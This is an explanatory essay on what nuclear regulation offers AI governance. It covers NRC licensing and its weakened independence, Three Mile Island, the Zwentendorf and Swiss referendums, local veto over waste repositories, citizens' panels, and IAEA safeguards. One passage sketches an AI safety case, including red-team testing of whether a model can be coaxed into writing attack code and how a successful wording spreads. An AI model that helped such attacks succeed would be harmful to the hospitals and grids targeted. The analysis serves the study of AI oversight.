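The NRC can also order a plant to shut down immediately, as it did in March 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years. In other cases the agency has hesitated. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio so it could be checked for cracks, but the NRC let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency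 had delayed largely to spare the owner the cost. Anyone may petition the NRC to act against a plant, but courts have held that they cannot review a refusal.

The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 sets out who pays for a nuclear accident. Before it, companies were unwilling to build plants because insurers would not cover a large accident. Each plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all American reactors pay up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. After a serious release of radiation, victims do not have to prove that anyone was negligent. In exchange, the companies' liability is capped at that total, and Congress promises only to consider what to do about the rest. The cap is partly a subsidy, because it makes accidents cheaper for the companies that might cause them. The shared payments also give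 every owner a financial interest in how well the others run their plants.

### Three Mile Island and Shoreham

On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania failed. The reactor shut down, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the system held too much water when it was losing water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and people nearby received very small doses of radiation.

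Three Mile Island was licensed, and its safety analysis covered a far larger leak than the one that led to the accident. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, which found that regulators had concentrated on big equipment failures and neglected small ones that human error could make worse. A valve similar to the one that stuck at Three Mile Island had stuck at Davis-Besse eighteen months earlier. An engineer at the manufacturer had warned that operators might turn off the cooling too soon, but nobody passed the warning on to Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It also thought that a mass of detailed rules could make plants less safe, because companies came to treat compliance as the goal.

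The utilities responded within months by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from rival companies, inspect and grade each plant about every two years, and a poor grade can raise the owner's insurance premium. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably contributed to these improvements, but tougher regulation, better training and new owners also changed the plants in those years. INPO had criticised the managers at Peach Bottom for years, with little effect until the NRC shut the plant down.

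INPO does poorly on disclosure. It shares plants' grades privately with executives, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Secrecy encourages people to admit mistakes, but it also keeps residents near a plant from learning that it ranked last. A similar body for AI companies could spread lessons quickly, but it would need the backing of a regulator with the power to shut down operations.

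The Shoreham plant on Long Island shows the opposite failure, because the public stopped it too late. Its owner announced the project in the 1960s at a cost of about $75 million and eventually spent more than $5 billion. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required workable emergency plans for the area around each reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that Long Island could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in an emergency plan, and the state's governor backed the county. The reactor ran only briefly, in low-power tests. In 1989 the owner agreed to hand it to the state for one dollar, and the NRC granted it a full-power licence that year even though it would not be used. Customers paid for the plant on their electricity bills for decades. The county's objection was serious, but it came ten years after the NRC's predecessor had allowed construction to start.

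NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, argues that hearings often worked because they exposed safety defects, and that a few utilities abandoned their plants rather than pay for repairs. It adds that the NRC never refused a licence to a utility that chose to finish its reactor. That record alone doesn't show whether the regulator was too weak or companies fixed what it told them to fix.

### Cost and delay

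Reactors that entered licensing in 1965 took an average of five years and nine months to reach commercial operation. Those that entered in 1968 averaged just over seven years, and in 1981 analysts expected the 1970 group to take more than twelve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission quotes outside economists and its own lawyers who blamed public hearings for part of the delay. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service blames the utilities for bad planning and construction.

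In a 2020 paper in the journal Joule, Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that supervision and other indirect work accounted for over half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, received their licence in 2012 and began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost about $35 billion instead of $14 billion. Most of that overrun came after the NRC had issued the licence, when builders were working from an unfinished design and the main contractor went bankrupt, so quicker hearings alone would not have made Vogtle cheap. Rules can still make construction more expensive, since a builder who changes a licensed design may need permission again.

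### The regulator's independence in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a proposed rule, summarises the order. The NRC must decide within 18 months whether to approve a new reactor, and within a year whether to let an existing one keep running. It must work on the revision with the Department of Government Efficiency, the president's cost-cutting team, and the White House budget office. In licensing, it must consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security as well as safety. This requirement brings back some of the conflict that led Congress to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress had already moved in this direction with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which told the NRC not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily.

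Much of the process that TerraPower went through has since changed. The NRC issued the Kemmerer permit under an older version of the hearing that the 1957 law requires, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). For later decisions, the NRC is replacing that hearing with an informal meeting, and Exchange Monitor (2026) reports that the meeting will come early in the staff's review instead of after it. Hearings on objections will also start before the staff finish their review. Most should take about a year and the simplest about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the independent advisers will concentrate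 on novel and safety-significant matters.

An early hearing has the advantage that the company can still change its plans, but it makes Cotter's problem worse. The March proposal would have gone further and stopped community groups from appearing without a lawyer. The NRC expected all its changes to contested hearings to save the public, industry and government $51.7 million over five years. That is small compared with the cost overrun at Vogtle, though the figure may leave out what a delayed plant costs its owner.

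While the NRC's rules were changing, its commissioners were losing their protection from dismissal. By law, the president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the commission, without giving any such cause. A similar dismissal at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, reached the Supreme Court. In Trump v. Slaughter, on 29 June 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that Congress cannot protect that agency's members from removal at will, and it overruled a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court ruled only on the Federal Trade Commission and on the same day upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve. But the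 majority said that an agency uses executive power whenever it "executes" the will of Congress against private parties. The NRC does that each time it grants a licence or closes a plant, so the president can very likely remove its members at will too.

The argument for letting the president dismiss commissioners is that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. The Kemeny Commission proposed replacing the NRC's five members with one administrator whom the president could dismiss, but Carter kept the five. The argument against it is that a commissioner may have to refuse a plant the president wants, and Davis-Besse suggests that even officials with secure terms find it hard to impose costs on an owner. Secure tenure was only one safeguard, and the Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can still require procedures, a minimum number of members or a supermajority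 before an agency acts. For an AI regulator in the United States, published reasons, hearings and appeals would have to provide the protection that secure terms once did.

### A licensing agency for AI

Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Altman also knew nuclear licensing as chair of Oklo, a reactor company whose application the NRC rejected in 2022 for lack of information. He chaired the company until April 2025.

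*AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), published in The National Interest by two analysts of competition with China, presents the 1954 Act as a model because it put private development under a single federal regulator and so helped the United States to lead. The Act did create an industry, but the same agency both regulated and promoted it, and American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978.

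Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and co-author of *Fission for Algorithms*, argued in 2023 that AI developers should define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate and then show that it is safe in those conditions, as builders of reactors and aircraft must. Guerra and Khlaaf object to nuclear companies' plans to have language models draft licensing documents, because they think the purpose of writing a safety case is for engineers to understand the plant and be able to explain why it is safe. The same objection would apply to an AI company that let a model write its own safety case.

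They also warn that AI's demand for electricity is weakening the licensing system that people propose to copy. AI companies want between 5 and 50 additional gigawatts by 2028, while a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and takes ten to twenty years to develop. The companies have invested in reactor firms, and governments cite an AI race as a reason to hurry. One target is the assumption behind radiation limits that every extra dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* objects that the orders make the NRC consult the Defense and Energy departments on these limits, although both have reasons to speed up AI and lack relevant experience. The conflict of interest is plausible, but the charge of inexperience is hard to accept for the Energy Department, which sets radiation limits at its own sites. AI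 is only part of the explanation, since scientists have argued about small doses for decades and the NRC's hearings had been getting shorter and less formal since at least 2004.

### What an AI safety case would have to show

Suppose the company from the opening section, whose model finds unknown flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids, has to apply for a licence before selling access. Its safety case might claim that a year of sales will add no more than a stated amount of harm from attacks on hospitals. To support that, it would have to show four things:

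1. How much the model helps an attacker beyond the tools that already exist.
2. That the model and its filters refuse attackers while still serving defenders.
3. That thieves cannot copy the weights.
4. That the company would notice misuse and cut it off before an attack succeeded.

For the second, suppose testers try 3,000 times to get working attack code and fail every time. If real attempts resemble the tests and are independent of one another, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that no more than about one in 1,000 would succeed (3 divided by 3,000). With a million malicious attempts a year, about 1,000 could still succeed. But real attempts are not independent, because once somebody finds a wording that works, thousands of people can copy it within hours. Reactor engineers face the same problem when a flood disables every backup pump at once. They can at least estimate how often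 a river floods, but attackers are harder to predict because they study the defences and adapt.

A deeper problem is that there is no agreed account of how AI models fail. The 2,200-degree limit is based on the chemistry of metal and steam, which any competent laboratory can check. No comparable theory predicts from a model's training how it will behave in untested situations. A regulator could still require tests, but it would not know how far the results generalise.

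Public bodies also have not settled how much risk from AI is tolerable. California's law treats an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, but that threshold does not set how often such an incident would be acceptable. The NRC's goal compares a plant's danger with the other risks its neighbours run. An AI model has no equivalent group of people living nearby, and the patients it endangers may be in a different country from the hospitals it protects. If Starr was right, engineers cannot decide on their own how much risk is tolerable, and a company certainly should not decide it for everyone else.

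Another difficulty is that AI companies change their products monthly, while the NRC's approval of a standard reactor design lasts 40 years. Nuclear law offers a partial solution. A plant's owner may make changes without asking the NRC, as long as they raise the risk of an accident no more than minimally and do not fall outside the licensed analysis in certain other ways. An AI licence could similarly cover a range of versions and require a new application when a model gains a dangerous skill, provided that tests can reliably detect the skill.

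Defining the use first, as Khlaaf advises, would make the task easier. A licence to supply the model to 200 vetted hospital security teams, with logs and a way to cut off access, needs a much smaller safety case than a licence to sell it to everyone. But defining the use would not address the risks inside the company. For those risks, the nearest equivalent of a construction permit would be permission to start training, which a regulator would have to decide on before anyone could test the model.

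### Does licensing protect incumbents?

Critics of licensing say that it would favor established companies. A large firm can spread the cost of lawyers and safety reports over much more revenue than a newcomer can. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, spent more than $500 million getting a design through the NRC. An open-weight developer might face a worse problem than cost, since it can't promise to monitor copies it doesn't control. Experts from the established companies would probably also help write the standards, because few other people know enough, which is one way regulatory capture begins.

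The law can partly answer this objection by exempting small developers. A threshold for training compute or capability would spare most start-ups and universities, and any company with the money to train a frontier model can also afford to explain why it is safe. A compute threshold needs regular revision, though, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Congress could also require licensing to consider competition. In 1970 it added an antitrust review to reactor licensing, partly to stop large utilities from using nuclear power to put small ones at a disadvantage, and in 2005 it dropped the review for new applications.

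Altman's change of mind shows only that one big company thinks it would lose more from licensing than it would gain, though some people cite it as proof that big companies in general do not want licensing. A licence could burden OpenAI and still keep out a rival that cannot afford to apply. Whether it did would depend on details such as the fees, the deadline for a decision, and whether a newcomer could appeal against standards that its competitors had drafted.

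## Citizens deciding directly: nuclear referendums, local consent and citizens' panels

Residents can argue at a licensing hearing, but the regulator decides. In a few cases, voters or panels of ordinary residents have had the power to decide, in one case about a reactor that was ready to run.

### Zwentendorf, 1978

The Zwentendorf plant, on the Danube upstream of Vienna, was meant to be Austria's first nuclear power station. The main parties, unions and employers all backed it, and until the mid-1970s hardly anyone objected. Bayer describes in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* how that agreement collapsed. Local protests grew into a national movement, and in the summer of 1978 the opposition People's Party declared the safety questions still open. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky did not want his Socialist Party to take sole responsibility for the plant, so he called a referendum, which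 polls suggested he would win comfortably.

The government had already tried persuasion. From October 1976 it sent experts for and against nuclear power to public meetings around the country, hoping to inform undecided people. Opponents filled the halls instead, and in Linz they occupied the stage. The share of Austrians who thought nuclear plants more dangerous than other power stations rose from 55% in May 1975 to 64% after the meetings. A plain-language booklet, which the Austrian Parliament printed with the government's nuclear report, began by saying that the plant would soon start up and that not everyone agreed. The operator's television advertisement promised "efficiency and independence", according to Haus der Geschichte Österreich's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. Voters heard both sides, but the official material treated the plant's opening as settled.

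Austrians can hold a binding referendum only on an act that parliament has passed. Starting a power station did not require an act, so the Socialists wrote one in order to hold a referendum. The ballot paper, as translated in Wikipedia's *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum*, asked whether parliament's resolution on the peaceful use of nuclear energy should become law, and named Zwentendorf in brackets.

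On 5 November, 1,606,308 people voted No and 1,576,839 voted Yes, according to *The year 1978*, a page on the plant's own website. Turnout was 64.1%. Vorarlberg, where people had campaigned against a planned Swiss reactor just over the border, voted 84.4% No, while Vienna voted 55.4% Yes. Kreisky had hinted shortly before the vote that he might resign if he lost. Bayer thinks the People's Party probably decided the result by not recommending a Yes vote, because many of its pro-nuclear supporters stayed at home.

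The No vote was binding, but it settled less than most voters probably assumed. It stopped the new act but did not ban nuclear power, and Kreisky's circle worried that the owners would go to court for an operating permit. Parliament therefore passed a ban unanimously within six weeks. A year later it resolved, also unanimously, that the ban should change only if two thirds of its members passed a bill and voters then approved it in another referendum.

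That resolution mattered, because public opinion soon turned in favour of the plant. In March 1985 the Socialists proposed a second vote in Heindl, Köck and Resch's *Bundesverfassungsgesetz betreffend die Durchführung einer Volksabstimmung über die friedliche Nutzung der Kernenergie* (1985). The motion was better drafted than the 1978 act because it specified that a Yes would repeal the ban and a No would make it part of the constitution. It won by 91 votes to 90, far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The Chernobyl disaster ended the argument a year later. The Austrian Parliament's *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich*, a constitutional law of 1999, now forbids building a nuclear power station or starting an existing one.

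The plant cost 14 billion schillings (about €1 billion), including upkeep and winding up, according to *After the referendum*, another page on its website. The owners claimed about 7.2 billion schillings from the state for expropriation and lost, according to a court decision published by JUSLINE. As at Shoreham, the public had its say only after the money had been spent. An AI referendum could easily come too late in the same way and have less effect, because nobody can recall published model weights, whereas Austria could leave a finished reactor switched off.

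### A municipality's right to refuse

Finland and Sweden sought consent earlier, and from the people who would live next to the site, when they needed somewhere to bury spent nuclear fuel permanently. Under Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, the government cannot approve a repository in principle unless the host municipality agrees. The waste company Posiva studied four municipalities in detail and chose Eurajoki, whose council voted 20 to 7 in favour in January 2000. Parliament approved the decision the following year by 159 votes to 3. The municipality can use its veto only at that early stage, so a later council cannot block a repository that is already being built.

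Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, began by looking for municipalities that would volunteer to host a repository for spent nuclear fuel. Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman in 1995 and Malå in 1997, rejected the idea, and SKB left. It then concentrated on places that already had nuclear plants and picked Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. A national fund financed by the nuclear industry paid for the municipality to hire its own experts. In 2018 the radiation regulator was ready to approve the plan, but an environmental court wanted more evidence that the copper canisters would resist corrosion. Östhammar's council voted in favor in 2020, by 38 votes to 7, and the government approved the plan in 2022. Swedish law lets the government override a municipal veto in exceptional cases, but Östhammar's consent made that unnecessary.

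Both decisions have held. In the United States, Congress overrode Nevada's objection to a repository at Yucca Mountain in 2002, and the country still has nowhere to bury its spent fuel. Consent probably explains only part of the difference. Eurajoki and Östhammar had lived with reactors for decades and depended on them for jobs, so they were unusually likely to agree.

The data centre that trains or runs an AI model has a host municipality, although the model itself does not. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, more than half of them in Ohio. They favoured limits in 40 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). They passed five complete bans, twelve partial bans and, in Maine, three six-month moratoriums. In Ohio, Wilmington refused to rezone four pieces of residential land, and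 Grove City now requires a public vote on very large developments, such as those covering more than 50 acres or drawing more than 20 megawatts. Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory. Three more local votes were due in December.

The near-unanimity is weaker evidence of national opinion than it seems, because data centres tend to reach the ballot where people are already fighting over one. Still, the measures passed in very different places. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure as the main concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution.

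These votes decide whether a building goes up on a particular piece of land, and sometimes on what terms. They do not settle any of the six decisions listed at the start, from beginning a training run to choosing who gets access. A company that loses in Ohio can build in another state and train the same model there. If enough places refuse, computing power will become scarcer and more expensive. That could slow AI development, but it would affect a hospital's diagnostic tool as well as a model that finds software flaws. Some people may be using these ballots to vote on AI itself because they have no other vote on it.

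### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered whether scientists should do a certain kind of research at all, a question much closer to the one about frontier models. Biologists had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. They voluntarily paused the riskiest experiments and drew up safety proposals at a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975. Those proposals became the basis of federal guidelines, which applied only to research with federal health funding.

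On the evening the guidelines came out in June 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a public hearing on the experiments planned at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The city then asked for a pause in the riskier work and appointed a review board of eight residents, none of whom worked in the field. They included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a structural engineer and a nurse. The board met in public twice a week through the autumn, as Issues in Science and Technology recounts. Scientists explained their plans to the board, which also staged debates between people who disagreed about the safety rules.

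The board recommended letting the research go ahead under stricter rules than the federal ones, including a city biohazards committee and regular inspections. Its advice was not binding, but the universities had good reason to take it seriously because the city council was threatening to ban the research completely if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. The council passed the rules as an ordinance in February 1977. Cambridge still regulates such research, and the city became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

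The article credits public participation with building the trust that let the industry grow. That is plausible, although companies also had an obvious reason to settle next to Harvard and MIT. The case does show that lay people could learn enough in a few months to write workable rules for laboratory research, and that strict rules did not drive the researchers away. But the board was lucky that the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared, and no one knows how well its rules would have worked for a really dangerous organism.

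A similar board could examine how an AI company uses an unreleased model on its own premises, which a licence for public release would not cover. The board would need access to the company's test results, and someone would need the power to stop the work while the board deliberated.

### Asking the public about AI

Most public exercises on AI have had more modest aims. In early 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends and asked what they wanted from AI in Europe. They heard from experts, deliberated and gave the government non-binding recommendations. Meta's Community Forum on generative AI, run with Stanford University in 2023, was a deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a representative sample, give the participants balanced briefings and time to question experts, and then survey them again. Its 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and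 the United States, discussed how chatbots should behave.

Anthropic went further in the same year and trained a research model on principles proposed by the public. About 1,000 Americans suggested principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions, producing 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic removed duplicates and rewrote the popular statements as a constitution for the model. Unlike Meta's participants, Anthropic's did not get briefings or group discussions. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model responses and compared their views with its written rules for model behaviour. OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on and changed some of the rules.

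Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for measuring how much power such a process transfers. They modelled it on the levels of automation used for self-driving cars:

- **Level 0:** the company or government decides alone.
- **Level 1:** a public process informs the decision. The authority chooses the question and interprets the answer.
- **Level 2:** participants write a decision that is ready to carry out. It takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand.
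- **Level 3:** the participants' decision is binding, provided it is feasible and within their remit.
- **Level 4:** a condition set in advance, such as a plan to deploy a certain kind of model, automatically starts a binding process.
- **Level 5:** democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place.

Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's forums at Level 1 and say that Anthropic's experiment arguably belongs there too. Anthropic later used one clause from the experiment to train a model it released. The experiment could have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had promised in advance how it would accept or reject the public's principles. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, reaches Level 4 because its rulings bind the company, but it was not designed to represent the public. Binding a company to an ill-informed decision could also be worse than not consulting the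 public, so the framework has a separate score for the quality of a process, which covers, for instance, whether participants were representative and well informed.

On this scale the Cambridge board falls between Levels 1 and 2, and Zwentendorf reached Level 3 on the narrow question of the act. Finland's veto works much like Level 4, since it doesn't depend on a government or company choosing to consult, although elected councillors hold it. The Finnish case also points to a weakness in relying on companies, because Eurajoki's veto was in a statute, while a company that can rewrite its own safety policy can usually rewrite its promise to a citizens' panel. Ovadya and colleagues list the legal ability to bind oneself among the conditions for higher levels, but a legislature can supply it more reliably than a company.

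### Difficulty, speed, power and borders

The best evidence that voters can misunderstand a technical question comes from Switzerland. In February 1979 the Swiss rejected, by 51.2% to 48.8%, an initiative on nuclear power. Its terms, set out in the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative* (1978), would have required local and cantonal voters to consent to new nuclear installations. In a survey straight afterwards, about 15% of No voters thought they had voted against building nuclear plants, according to Swissvotes. That would be roughly 145,000 people, in a vote decided by about 45,000. Some Yes voters may have been confused too, and the initiative also needed a majority of cantons, so the misunderstanding may not have changed the outcome.

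A panel has an advantage here because its members have time to learn. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate gave 150 people, chosen by lot, seven sessions with legal and technical experts, and they produced 149 proposals. However, Ter-Minassian also reports that some members felt the experts were steering them, and that activists lobbied members near the venue. For AI, citizens could decide how much risk is acceptable, which experts have no special authority to settle, and leave experts to judge whether tests are sound and whether a model meets that standard. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a democratic process might suit decisions such as setting safety thresholds for release.

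This division of labour also helps with speed. Cambridge took about eight months to make its rules. Companies update their models monthly, so repeating that process for each new one would take far too long. A panel could set a threshold once and revisit it every year or two. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes need not be slow if people invest in better ones, and that companies can run them faster than governments can regulate. But the quick exercises so far have been advisory. A process that could block a valuable product would attract lawyers and lobbyists, who would probably slow it down.

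The charge that consultation is a show of listening is harder to answer. President Macron promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without a filter", but the government then weakened several of the main ones in its 2021 climate law. Brazil held hearings and consultations on its AI bill, but Ter-Minassian could not tell how far they had influenced the text. A company can also be tempted to ask the public how a chatbot should talk about politics but never whether to build the next model. The levels at least let organisers say before an exercise begins how much power the participants will have. Doing so would not have forced Macron to keep his promise, but it would have made it harder for him to be vague about what he was promising.

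Even a binding vote applies only in the country that holds it. Some 20,000 people demonstrated in Vorarlberg against the Swiss reactor, but they could not vote in Switzerland. Austria kept its own plant shut, but fallout from Chernobyl still reached the country in 1986. A frontier model released in California is available almost everywhere within hours, so a vote by Americans would decide a risk for billions of people who had no vote. Ovadya and colleagues point out that organisers can draw a panel from many countries, as Meta did from four. Governments would still have to be willing to carry out the panel's decisions. Austria's experience suggests that a government may be able to get little from its neighbours. It persuaded Czechoslovakia to share information if a reactor had an accident, but this gave Austria no say in whether the reactor should run.

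## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspecting states

No government can control a technology on its own if other countries are free to develop it. In 1946 the United States proposed taking the dangerous parts of atomic energy away from every nation, including itself. The plan failed, and eleven years later states accepted a more modest arrangement, the IAEA, which many people now want to copy for AI.

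### International ownership, and why it failed

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department appointed five consultants, among them Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. They began by looking for a good inspection system, but within two months they agreed unanimously that inspection alone could not work. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explained that making fuel for power stations involves mostly the same steps as making explosives for bombs. If nations could lawfully make the fuel, inspectors would have to guess whether they intended to make bombs. One plant for enriching uranium, which means concentrating the form that bombs need, would take about 300 inspectors. They would have to understand the plant as well as its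 operators did, yet the work would be too dreary to attract able scientists.

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do other research and run safer power reactors under its licence. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country gained a large advantage if the scheme collapsed.

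The plan depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, revised the American proposal before presenting it to the United Nations in June 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists his main changes. He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no country able to veto it. Private companies would keep mining and refining uranium. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats the punishment clause as his one major change, but the survey must have looked at least as threatening to Moscow.

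Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the veto would stay. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

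The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. Papers described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin nevertheless approved a proposal in November for permanent inspection bodies, though inside the Security Council system. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko concluded forty years later that neither Stalin nor Truman would have given up atomic weapons. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, better drafting would not have saved the plan. They add that the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war.

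### The bargain of 1957 and 1968

In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed a different approach, in which countries would get help with peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted limits and oversight. The IAEA opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverted it to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, use accounting and inspection to show whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

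The IAEA both promotes and controls nuclear technology. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission partly for combining these roles, but a country without reactors had little reason to admit IAEA inspectors unless it got help in return. Hatz notes in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* that the programme also sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

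The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the exchange into a general rule. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty requires inspection only of members without nuclear weapons, and the five accept it only where they volunteer. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

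### How safeguards work

For an ordinary member of the treaty, safeguards involve five steps:

1. **Declaration.** The state tells the agency what nuclear material it has and gives it the design of each plant, so that inspectors can work out where material could leave.
2. **Accounts.** The plant records everything that arrives, leaves or changes form, and the state sends reports to the agency.
3. **Seals and cameras.** Inspectors seal containers and install cameras, so that they can tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.
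4. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare the books with the plant. They count containers, weigh them, measure their radiation and take samples.
5. **Report.** The agency draws a conclusion about each state every year and reports to its Board of Governors.

To judge how much missing material would matter, the agency uses the *significant quantity*, which it defines as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses in manufacture.

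Suppose a store begins the year with 90 cans of plutonium oxide, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. It receives 25 cans and ships 15, so its records list 100. Four cans contain 8 kg of plutonium, which is one significant quantity. If a thief has replaced four cans with dummies, an inspector who tests 44 cans chosen at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy. A thief could also get 8 kg by taking 80 grams from every can, so the inspector has to measure some cans very precisely as well as count them all.

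The visits also have to be frequent enough. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium oxide into bomb parts in one to three weeks, and it aims to detect a loss of such material within a month. For plutonium still in used reactor fuel, which takes one to three months to convert, the goal is three months, according to an agency glossary reproduced by the NRC.

Accounting works much less well where plutonium flows through pipes as a liquid. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, may handle 8,000 kg in a year. A 1% measurement error would make the books wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody had stolen anything. Inspectors therefore rely more on cameras, seals and frequent checks at such plants.

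The figure of 8 kg is open to challenge. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the amount an advanced weapons programme needs as low as 3.5 kg, and the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the agency has not lowered its figure because halving it would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money. Physics sets a rough range for the threshold, but budgets and politics also influenced the choice of 8 kg.

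### What Iraq hid

Iraq belonged to the treaty, and through the 1980s inspectors regularly confirmed that its declared material was where it should be. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, the site the agency had been visiting, in buildings that its inspectors had no routine right to enter. One method was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned as inefficient.

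The agency's accounts covered only what Iraq had declared, so the accounting itself had not failed. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts the protocol must also report on activities such as uranium mining, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and relevant research. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect particles too small to see.

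States may refuse the protocol. By June 2025, 191 had safeguards agreements and 144 had the protocol in force, according to the IAEA (2025). The agency can conclude that *all* of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the country has both a safeguards agreement and the protocol in force. It had reached that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

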